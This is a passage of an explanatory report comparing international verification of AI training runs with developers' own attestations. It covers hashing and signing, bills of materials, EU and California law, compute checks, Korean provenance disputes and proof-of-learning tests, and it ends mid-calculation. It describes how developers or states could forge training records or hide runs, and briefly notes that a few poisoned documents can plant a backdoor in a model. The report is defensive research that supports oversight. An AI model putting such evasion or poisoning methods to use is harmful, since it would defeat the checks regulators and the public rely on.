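# Verifying AI training runs: international compute agreements compared with developers' own attestations

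## What is being verified, and who has to be convinced?

Verification of AI training means that one party checks what another party says about how it made an AI model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists some of the claims at issue: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, and the size of its computing resources. It adds that the check must not reveal the developer's secrets, a condition that causes much of the difficulty. Verification matters to governments because a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Everyone else has a stake too, since they mostly have to trust companies' own accounts of how they trained the models they release.

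A company might train a model by using several thousand AI chips in a data centre to process text for some months. Under a treaty on AI training, a declaration would list the run's data centre, chips, dates, code and data. When the company releases the model, it also describes the run in the accompanying document, perhaps in a few paragraphs on data and method. The two descriptions have different readers, who can demand to see different things.

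A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, using a batch of data at each step to make the model slightly better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) it takes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed design for checking training runs through the chips that perform them. It puts the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would keep about 4,000 chips busy for a year.

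Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and they put frontier development in early 2025 near hundreds of thousands of chips. Treaty proposals mostly concern runs of this size, so they largely leave out small models and low-compute retraining of models that others have published.

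During a training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out months of work. Checkpoints are huge and very valuable files, so a developer that wants to commit to a checkpoint's contents without handing it over can publish a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes and does not reveal what is in it. Someone who receives the hash today and the file next year can check whether the file has changed. A digital signature ties a message, such as a hash, to the holder of a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the keyholder can produce it. A developer can still describe a run falsely and publish a signed hash of its checkpoint that passes every test, because neither tool checks whether the description is true.

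### Provers and verifiers

The literature borrows two roles from computer security: the prover, whose training is in question, and the verifier, who checks the prover's claims. For Baker and colleagues, the prover may be a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can hold both roles at once, because some agreements require each state to demonstrate its own compliance while checking that of its peers.

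Shavit assumes the prover is a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party does not throw the inspectors out, because refusal would itself be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit. The verifier therefore has to make violations likely to be discovered, but not impossible. This assumption makes verification easier by leaving out a state that quits an agreement openly, or one that no longer cares about discovery because it expects to finish the forbidden model first. Shavit makes the task harder in other respects, wanting the system to withstand government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and supply chains, and allowing for a cheat who would pay double the cost of a run to keep it hidden.

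Provers and verifiers meet in three quite different relationships.

The public has almost no power to verify a developer's claims about training. Customers, researchers and journalists cannot enter the data centre or demand the training data. If the model is open-weight, meaning its weights are published, they can run it on their own machines and examine its internals; otherwise they can only send it questions. The developer chooses what to disclose, and the usual result is self-attestation, a developer's own statement, signed or unsigned, about how it trained a model, with no independent check. Discussing the reports that national rules already require of developers, the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

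A company's own government can compel it to comply, using civil and criminal penalties. Financial regulators already require firms to keep records that prove compliance. A company may still cheat, but it needs the help of employees, any of whom may talk, and it has to cheat on premises that the authorities can search.

No court has authority over two rival states, so the verifier sees only what the prover agrees to show it or what its own satellites and intelligence services find. Harack and colleagues call these cooperative and unilateral verification. They expect unilateral verification to reveal little about computations, since a state cannot reliably learn from outside what another state's data centres compute. A state also has means of cheating that a company lacks. It can order several firms to lend chips to one forbidden run, so that each firm's share looks small, and it may have influence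 over the chipmaker whose hardware is supposed to produce the evidence. Inspections also carry a risk for the prover, because letting a rival's inspector read a model's weights in effect gives the rival the model.

No treaty with this kind of verification is in force as of early December 2026, although *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Two recent understandings between the United States and China do not limit training. In September, the two countries agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

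Experts disagree about whether states could verify such a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are unverifiable today but could be verified after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a much wider range of expert opinion on hardware-based verification, with some estimating that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars and others considering it impossible. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of mostly Chinese and Western academics and policy researchers, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing.

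### Declared and undeclared runs

Shavit writes mainly about governments as verifiers, but turns to the public near the end, suggesting that responsible companies could publish hashed records of their large training runs. Shavit cautions that these records would not prove that the companies had not also secretly trained other models.

The caveat distinguishes the claim that a declared run happened as described from the claim that no undeclared run took place. A prover can support the first claim with its own records of the run, which it may be glad to show. But no amount of such records can support the second, because the verifier would need to know what chips exist and what all of them were doing. For example, a company could document the training of its released model completely and accurately while training another model in the next building that it never mentions.

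Which claim matters depends on who has to be convinced. Someone who wants to build a product on a released model cares mainly about that model, and can often ignore whatever else the developer has trained. A rival state cares a great deal about those other training runs, because a limit that applies only to declared runs does not restrain anyone willing to leave a run out of the declaration.

Baker and colleagues split each claim again and arrive at four subgoals.

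| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | What a violation could look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared models and outputs were generated as claimed | The prover declares one dataset and trains on another |
| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | The prover openly declares data that contain prohibited biological sequences |
| 2A | All use of known data centres is accounted for | A declared data centre runs a second, secret training job |
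| 2B | There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | The prover trains on chips that it never reported |

Subgoals 1A and 1B are separate because a declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something forbidden that the developer hopes nobody will notice. Testing a model for dangerous abilities (1B) is of little use until the verifier knows that the model came from the declared run (1A). Subgoals 2A and 2B divide the search for undeclared runs by place, since a cheat can misuse chips the verifier knows about or acquire chips it doesn't know about.

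If all four subgoals are met, the prover has made no forbidden large-scale use of computing. A prover who wants to cheat will look for the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would catch a violation nine times in ten at three of the subgoals and twice in ten at the fourth. Against a sensible opponent, its detection rate is about two in ten. Baker and colleagues note an exception, in which a prover might commit a small violation under each subgoal, none large enough to count by itself. They suggest setting lower thresholds for the separate subgoals.

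Other researchers have adopted the scheme, partly because it makes clear what a proposal leaves out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The paper places this work under 1A and 2A and says that hidden data centres are fully outside its scope. A developer vouching for a released model takes on much less, because its statements fall almost entirely under 1A and 1B. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier who wants only a narrow claim of this sort can skip or simplify some of the subgoals.

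None of the four is about whether the rule is a good one. A verifier could prove that a run stayed below a FLOP limit, and the model could still be dangerous. Choosing technical limits that correspond to the danger is a separate, unsolved problem.

### Evidence in the finished model

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why examining the model itself, through checks on public AI products, falls short. A model that its developer never releases cannot be checked in this way. A dishonest developer may recognise the testers, for instance by their network addresses or the wording of their questions, and make the model behave better for them. And some questions concern the model's history, such as whether a model that is easy to misuse had its safeguards trained away or had poor ones to begin with. Publishing the weights largely removes the worry about recognised testers, because they can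 run the model on their own computers, but it does not reveal the model's history.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers interpretability, the study of what goes on within a model's weights, currently inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. Even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly concludes that these methods do not yet provide definitive evidence that all experts would accept.

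The weights do carry a trace of the run, however, and Shavit's whole design depends on it. The final weights are the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) and the sequence of data. Even a fragment of them contains millions of values, so a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same fragment. The full record of a run is enough to recompute the weights, at least approximately, but the weights alone don't reveal the complete list of data, the order in which it was used or the FLOP spent. The verifier therefore needs a record from the prover, which it can check against the weights.

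Watching the data centre from outside does not show what a model is being trained for either. Shavit observes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

### Repeating the run

The natural way to check a prover's record of a training run is to train the model again from the same data and settings and see whether the same weights come out, but this is impractical for a large run.

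The computing power and time required are alone nearly enough to make repeating a training run impractical. Repeating the 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP run described earlier would occupy another 4,000 chips for a year, by which time the original model would have been in use for a year. A verifier that repeated every declared run would need about as much computing power as all the provers together had used for training.

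Secrecy is an obstacle to repeating a training run even when the verifier can afford it. The verifier needs the code, data and settings, which are among the developer's most closely guarded assets, and it ends up with a working copy of the model. Between rival states, that would defeat the purpose. Publishing the model's weights only partly eases the problem, because the developer can still keep the data and training method secret.

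Chips round their results, and when many of them add up partial sums, the order of the additions can vary between repetitions, which changes the rounding. The differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the one before, so two honest repetitions of the same run gradually drift apart. Their final weights will not be identical, and the hashes of those weights will not match even approximately. The verifier therefore has to decide how close the weights must be, but a forger can also exploit any tolerance allowed to an honest prover.

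Even an exact match would leave some doubt, because a prover might construct a second, false record that leads to the same weights. In Shavit's simplest example, a prover claims that the weights were randomly initialized and had not yet been trained. For these reasons, proposals generally have the verifier repeat only short segments of a run, between consecutive checkpoints, and look for other ways to catch a false record.

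## What does a developer vouch for today when it releases a model?

A developer that releases a model usually publishes a model card, a short fact sheet in a fairly standard layout, and sometimes a longer technical report. The South Korean company Upstage published both in July 2026 for Solar Open 2, an open-weight language model. The card, *Solar Open 2*, lists the number of weights, the type of chip, the amount of training text and the total chip time. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training stages and states that 60% of the main training mixture was synthetic data and that Upstage copied 2.3% of the starting weights from its previous model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that model cards often omit how much harmful data the developer filtered out and how much compute the filtering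 took, which makes filtering methods hard to compare.

All of this is self-attestation, and outsiders cannot check much of it against the weights. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) states that its model MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", meaning that it was not first trained on the kind of worked solutions that other reasoning models produce. To check this, a competitor would have to search Microsoft's training data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls model cards self-declared statements because their creators write them by hand.

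### Signing the weights

Someone who downloads a model from a public site also has to trust that nobody altered the files on the way. A digital signature removes that worry. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software that now covers AI models:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the settings, and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
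2. The developer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that login.
3. The program signs the manifest with the key.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signing. The log is append-only: its operators can add entries, but anyone who monitors it would notice if they changed or removed an old one.
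5. The program packs the manifest, signature, certificate and details of the log entry into one small file, which the developer publishes next to the model.

To check the model, a user specifies whose signature to expect. The program then recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and confirms the signature, the certificate and the log entry. In Red Hat's demonstration with a small IBM language model, the check succeeds at first, then fails after the user deletes a settings file.

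In the same demonstration, the user downloads IBM's model from a public site and signs it under a different name, using a login unconnected to IBM. The signature is valid and proves that the holder of that login vouched for exactly these files, while the log entry shows that the files existed by a certain date. The signature does not prove that the signer trained the model, or that anything in the model card is true. Anyone checking a signature therefore has to know in advance which identity belongs to the real developer.

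*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes claims that a file is unchanged, claims that a certain process and certain inputs produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", so users must decide whether to trust A. If they later learn that A signed a false claim, they trust A less. This gives a company with a reputation a reason to be honest, but only if users can find out when a claim is false, which they often can't do for claims about training data.

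CoSAI also advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could swap the files in between. Signing today mostly happens at publication. Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a format designed mainly to show that files are intact. When CoSAI published its guide in September 2025, the software did not yet support signed claims about how a model was made, though this was planned for later versions.

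### Bills of materials

Signed claims about training need a standard list of what to claim. Software companies already use bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in a program, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Using a standard format adds little evidence that the claims are true. For example, ALOHA, a tool described by Vandendriessche and colleagues, compiles a bill of materials from what a developer has already posted on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, so any false information in the posts is copied into the bill.

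*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a fuller set of training claims. The developer would record the dataset versions and sampling rules, the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a hash of the training logs. It would then sign these claims together with the hash of the finished model, so that nobody could pass them off as a description of another model. A company would check this evidence automatically before letting the model into its systems, and would quarantine the model if any evidence was missing or inconsistent. This is a position paper with planned experiments but no results yet. The scheme would catch a record that was forged or attached to the wrong model, but not a false one that the developer signed itself.

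AIBoMGen, presented in January 2026 by Vandendriessche and colleagues at Ghent University and imec, goes further by having the training platform, rather than the developer, produce the record. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings to the platform, but cannot log in to the machines or run its own code on them. The platform trains the model with a fixed program inside an isolated container and collects information about the software and hardware as it does so. When training ends, the platform computes hashes of the dataset, the starting model, the settings, the finished model, the test results and the logs, puts them in a bill of materials, and signs the bill with its own key. Anyone with the platform's public key can verify the bill and check any of the files against it.

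Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds per training job on a desktop-class machine with one consumer graphics card. The jobs lasted from 13 seconds to nearly four minutes.

Developers can't use custom code on the platform. It runs only approved workflows, currently classification and prediction tasks on tables and images in the TensorFlow framework. Frontier developers write much of their own training code and constantly change it, so this restriction would exclude them. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, unsuitable for production use. They also list attacks that it would miss: a correctly formatted but deliberately poisoned dataset, a break-out from the container, and theft of the signing key. The platform would also miss a false history for the starting model, because it hashes the model without checking where it came from.

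AIBoMGen also requires users to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. The operator is the root of trust, the part of a system that everyone assumes to be honest and nobody checks. AIBoMGen suggests that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. It relies on a trusted operator rather than secure hardware, which several similar projects use, to avoid the expense and the dependence on particular chips.

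### Legal duties and penalties

The law can penalize false statements without new technology. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training compute, training time, energy use and the type and origin of the data. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The public receives only a summary of the training content, which follows a Commission template. The Act exempts most free and open-source models from the documentation duty but still requires the summary. Developers must also notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because the Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. Models above this threshold do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, includes a standard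 form for most of these details.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. However, the documentation that the AI Office receives is still the developer's own account, and the Commission can't fine a developer for an error that nobody has noticed.

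California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They must publish a transparency report with each new model, but they don't have to disclose the training compute or describe the training data in it. (A separate state law, AB 2013, requires summaries of training datasets.) SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether they follow their published safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules probably don't cover a false claim about whose weights a company started from, unless the claim bears on catastrophic risk.

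### Do the numbers fit together?

Some published figures constrain each other, so an outsider can check whether they are compatible. The usual estimate for the compute of a training run, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments that the model reads. The factor of 6 comes from adding the operations each weight requires per token: about two when the model makes a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four when the training program calculates how to adjust the weight. Solar Open 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, so the calculation counts only the 15 billion parameters active for any one token, out of 250 billion in total.

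Upstage reports about 12 trillion training tokens and 2 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's B200. The check then takes three lines:

- 6 × (15 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (12 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 1.08 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP
- 2,000,000 hours × 3,600 = 7.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds
- 1.08 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 7.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, or 150 trillion per chip

A B200 can perform at most about 2,250 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so on these figures the chips ran at just under 7% of their maximum speed. Training never reaches the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on the older H100 chip and uses this as a realistic range. The Italian-English model in *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged about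 21%, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) mentions cases below 10%.

The published figures are therefore possible. They would fail the check if all 250 billion parameters were active for every token, because each chip would then have needed 2,500 trillion operations per second, more than its 16-bit maximum. (With 8-bit arithmetic the maximum doubles, so a careful checker also has to ask about the number format.)

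A low result is harder to interpret than an impossible one. At 40% of the maximum speed, 2 million chip-hours would cover about six runs of this size, and at EngGPT2's 21%, about three. Upstage may have had trouble using its chips efficiently, or the total may include a lot of work besides the main run. The model card does not specify what the hours cover. By contrast, *EngGPT2* splits its roughly 250,000 chip-hours by phase, with about 235,000 for the main training, in a section on whether the model counts as general-purpose AI.

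Upstage's technical report describes several kinds of work that the formula leaves out. The company first tested design choices on smaller models. These experiments used little compute. The longest comparison, on a model with 1 billion active parameters and 671 billion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than half a percent of the main run. After the main run, Upstage trained twelve specialist models for areas such as coding and office work, and then trained the final model to imitate them. Part of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating those attempts takes compute that a count of training text does not include. The formula would also omit any runs that crashed or that the company abandoned.

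A developer's chip time can also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Solar Open 2's main training mixture contains roughly 6 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 15 billion active parameters would have needed 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to write them, a sixth of the compute used in the main run. A larger model would have needed more. If another company's model wrote the tokens, Upstage's chip time would not include that compute.

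*It's All Training* (2026) shows how large such omissions can be, even in a project that kept good records. Its team used 16,044 hours on H100 chips to build a synthetic training corpus. The final version took only 6,145 of those hours, and development took the rest. Even the 16,044-hour total excludes thousands of requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote training examples for the smaller models that generated the corpus.

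The check also relies on the developer for most of its inputs. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but the token count and chip time come from the developer, which could choose false figures that agree with each other. The check is good at catching careless errors and implausible claims.

### Does one model descend from another?

Published weights allow stronger tests of where a model came from, because anyone can download two models and compare their weights. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and scores how closely they point in the same direction. Identical lists score 100%. Most of a model's weights start out as random numbers centred on zero, so two unrelated lists of a million such weights should typically score only about 0.1%. A score near 100% over millions of weights is therefore very hard to explain except by copying.

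Whether a test finds that two models are related depends on which weights the tester compares. Upstage, for example, has disclosed that it copied 5.69 billion weights from Solar Open 1 into Solar Open 2, mostly in the parts that handle the vocabulary and the attention mechanism, which relates words to each other. It started nearly all the rest, about 242 billion weights in the model's "experts", from random values. A tester who compared only the experts would conclude that the two models were unrelated. Training on 12 trillion tokens has also changed the copied weights, so a test would have to measure how much similarity remains.

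A match is better evidence than the lack of one, because heavy retraining can remove the resemblance. A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of an existing one without copying any weights, so such tests cannot check Microsoft's claim about reasoning traces.

### Two disputes in South Korea

South Korea made a model's origin a condition of government support. Its science ministry runs a competition to develop national AI models, with two finalists due in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Teams may use open-source tools but must train their models "from scratch", starting with newly initialized weights (The Korea Times, 2026, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*). In January 2026, shortly before the first evaluation, outsiders accused two of the five teams of breaking this rule.

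Upstage was one of them. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Psionic AI, alleged that the company had derived Solar Open 100B, the predecessor of Solar Open 2, from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling factors that keep the signals inside a model within a stable range.

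Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, also broadcast on YouTube. It disclosed the model's training records, and its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that LayerNorm parameters would look alike in any two models of this general type. A simple calculation supports his argument. These parameters normally start at 1 and tend to stay positive during training, so even lists from two unrelated models have a high cosine similarity. If both lists have the same average *m* and standard deviation *s*, their expected similarity is about *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²). With a standard deviation of 18% of the average, this is roughly 97%. Ko's figure is therefore about what one would expect from two unrelated models, and comparing GLM with a few unrelated models would have shown this.

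Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking further. The accusation had also drawn attention to Upstage's code for running the finished model. Parts of that code came from an open-source library, which is not evidence of where the weights came from. Upstage told Digital Today that the licence allowed it to use the library's code, and it corrected the licence notice.

The case against Naver Cloud used the same measure but ended differently. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that an analysis found a similarity of 99.51% between Naver's vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can use, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Here the comparison covered the encoder's weights, where unrelated models should score near zero, and Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. According to Digital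 Today, the encoder was in a model called HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, and Naver maintained that it had developed the core of its models entirely by itself. The finding did not contradict that claim, because a match in one component does not show where the others came from.

The ministry disqualified Naver on 15 January. In Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), officials explain that a team may build on open-source work only if it resets the weights and retrains them on its own data. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Alibaba's, but it submitted this explanation after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry did not consider it. Upstage advanced to the next round. Evaluators had criticised both Upstage and SK Telecom, another contestant, over their references to open-source models, but did not treat this as grounds for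 exclusion. The ministry said it would refine the "from scratch" criterion before the second evaluation.

The ministry also had access that the public usually lacks. Ten outside specialists reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs, which the companies had good reason to hand over because they were seeking state support. Logs can expose a poorly fabricated account, for instance if the dates are inconsistent or the model performs suspiciously well at the start of training. But the developer's own computers write the logs, and reading them does not establish that the training they describe produced the released weights.

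## Can a training record be checked without repeating the run?

The specialists who read the training logs in the South Korean competition could judge whether the logs were plausible. To show that the logged training produced the released weights, someone has to redo part of the computation and compare the results. Since at least 2021, researchers have looked for ways to do this with a small fraction of the run's compute. Most of their methods start from a training transcript, a record of the settings, the random seed, the data in training order, and the checkpoints.

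### Proof-of-learning

The idea comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who were thinking mainly about ownership. If two parties both claim to have trained a model, the one that really did so should be able to prove it, because only that party has a record of the weights along the way. Their method has five steps:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records the settings, the data items it used at each step, and a hash of those items.
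2. The developer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have had it first.
3. The verifier examines the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If training started from an earlier model, the developer must supply a proof for that model too.
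4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and selects the largest moves.
5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data and settings.

The verifier then compares the replayed weights *W′* with the recorded weights *W* and accepts the segment if

distance(*W′*, *W*) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between honest repetitions. It depends on the chips, the model, the data and the length of the segment, so the verifier has to calibrate it beforehand. Jia and colleagues suggest using the average size of a few ordinary training steps. They replay the largest weight changes because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, so an invented stretch of the record would probably contain an unusually large change.

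A developer with private data can withhold the data until the verifier has chosen which segments to check, then reveal only the items used in those segments. The published hashes prevent the developer from substituting other items.

The main burden on the developer is storage. One copy of the weights of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes about 810 gigabytes, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), so a hundred copies take about 81 terabytes. An exact replay also needs the optimizer state, the running averages the training program keeps for each weight to calculate its next adjustment. Saving checkpoints more often makes each replay shorter but takes more space.

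Proof-of-learning is designed to stop someone who wants to forge a training record with less work than honest training takes and who doesn't know the random choices made in the real run. Later papers showed that even this limited attacker could get forged records past the original checks. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of models whose developers publish everything, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) judge that the method is not robust enough to give sufficient guarantees.

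### A prover who has the real record

Unlike a thief, a developer that breaks a treaty trained the model itself, so it has the true transcript, which includes the forbidden data. It wants to forge a second transcript that lists only permitted data and ends in the same weights. It may also be willing to spend as much on the forgery as it spent on the run.

Shavit calls the resulting problem proof of training transcript. A solution would consist of rules that the prover follows while training and tests that the verifier applies afterwards. The tests should accept a true transcript with high probability and take the verifier no longer than time *J*. They should reject substantially different transcripts unless the forger has spent at least time *F*. In an ownership dispute, it may be enough for *F* to equal the time training takes. Under a treaty, *F* has to be so much longer that no government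 would spend it. Shavit defined the problem in 2023 but left it unsolved.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a slightly narrower problem, proof of training data, which does not require the verifier to confirm the settings. A transcript must be faithful, meaning that its checkpoints came from training on the listed data, and unique, meaning that nobody can find another dataset such that training on it would produce the same final weights. Replaying the run can test faithfulness but not uniqueness, because a transcript for the other dataset would also replay perfectly. The verifier therefore has to restrict in advance which training runs count as valid.

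### Fixing the seed and the data order

Their restriction takes away the developer's freedom to choose the random seed. The developer must calculate the seed *s* from the data:

*s* = *H*( *H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>), *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>), …, *H*(*d<sub>a</sub>*), *r* )

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>a</sub>* are the data items, and *r* is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model reads the data. Anyone who has the hashes of the data can recalculate the seed and check whether the developer followed the rule.

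Because the seed depends on the training data, changing one comma in one document gives a completely different starting point and reading order. A forger who replaces a forbidden document with a harmless one gets an order that does not fit the checkpoints. The rule also prevents the developer from writing special data to push the weights towards a chosen result, because all the data must be fixed before the developer knows what the weights will be when the model reads it. Choi and colleagues argue that this makes a second valid dataset extremely hard to find, but they do not prove it, and they describe their tests as heuristics.

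Shavit would add proof of timing. The prover would hash its settings and data before training starts, and the chips would log that hash, which shows that the prover committed to both before the weights existed. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover would then have to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

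These commitments don't work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts become the training data and nobody knows them in advance. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023; for example, Upstage's final training of Solar Open 2 included reinforcement learning. When data arrive in large batches, however, the developer can calculate a new seed for each batch.

### What the model remembers

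Replay is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that a verifier could apply to every segment. They found one in the way language models briefly remember what they have just read. Their measure of memorization for a text *d* at a checkpoint *W* is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on held-out texts at *W*) − (loss on *d* at *W*).

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and held-out texts are ones the developer has kept out of training. If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.2 and the loss on *d* is 3.1, then *M* is the difference, 0.1, and the model predicts *d* slightly better than the average held-out text. The seed determines which texts are held out, so the developer can't pick convenient ones.

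In an honest run, *M* is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on a text, then gradually declines. The verifier checks for this peak in a small sample of texts from each segment, which requires running the model but not training it.

A variant estimates the largest share of the declared data that the developer could have skipped. The verifier calculates how much *M* rose over a segment for each sampled text, and finds the level below which a tenth of the held-out texts fall. Texts the developer trained on should rarely fall that low, but about a tenth of any skipped texts should, because they behave like held-out ones. If 4% of the segment's declared texts fall below that level, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of the segment, since skipping more would have put more than 4% there.

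In the main experiments, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Parts of two different runs joined together | The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the texts listed before it |
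| Invented checkpoints between real ones | The loss curve looks normal, but the memorization peaks are missing |
| Undeclared data added to one segment (50% more web text, or 5% more from GitHub) | The memorization test finds nothing; the weights move unusually far, and a replay exposes the difference |
| Declared data partly skipped (5%, 50% or 95% of a segment) | The skipping test separates these segments from honest ones with a 1% sample of the data |

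The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit EleutherAI, which has published the exact order of their training data. In models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the peak became clearer as the models grew. This is encouraging for frontier models, although they are hundreds of times larger. The peak was weaker near the end of training, when adjustments to the weights become smaller.

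The new tests use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, assuming the verifier samples 1% of the data and running a model on a text takes a third as much compute as training on it. For the run described earlier that occupied 4,000 chips for a year, that would be about 52 chips for a year. But the 1.3% does not include replay, and only replay reliably exposes added data. Replaying one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

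The tests are also likely to miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. This matters because, as Zingg and colleagues note, a few poisoned documents can often give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

To replay a segment of training, the verifier needs the data, weights and code, which a rival state's developer would never hand over. Shavit proposes that the developer send only hashes at first, and later load the real files onto a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides accept and keep disconnected from the outside world. The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a disputed segment itself, saving checkpoints more often, and keep subdividing it until the pieces are small enough for the verifier to replay.

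### How much does random replay catch?

Suppose a verifier replays each training step with probability *p*, and the developer can't predict which steps it will choose. If *k* steps are false, and a replay always exposes a false step, the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

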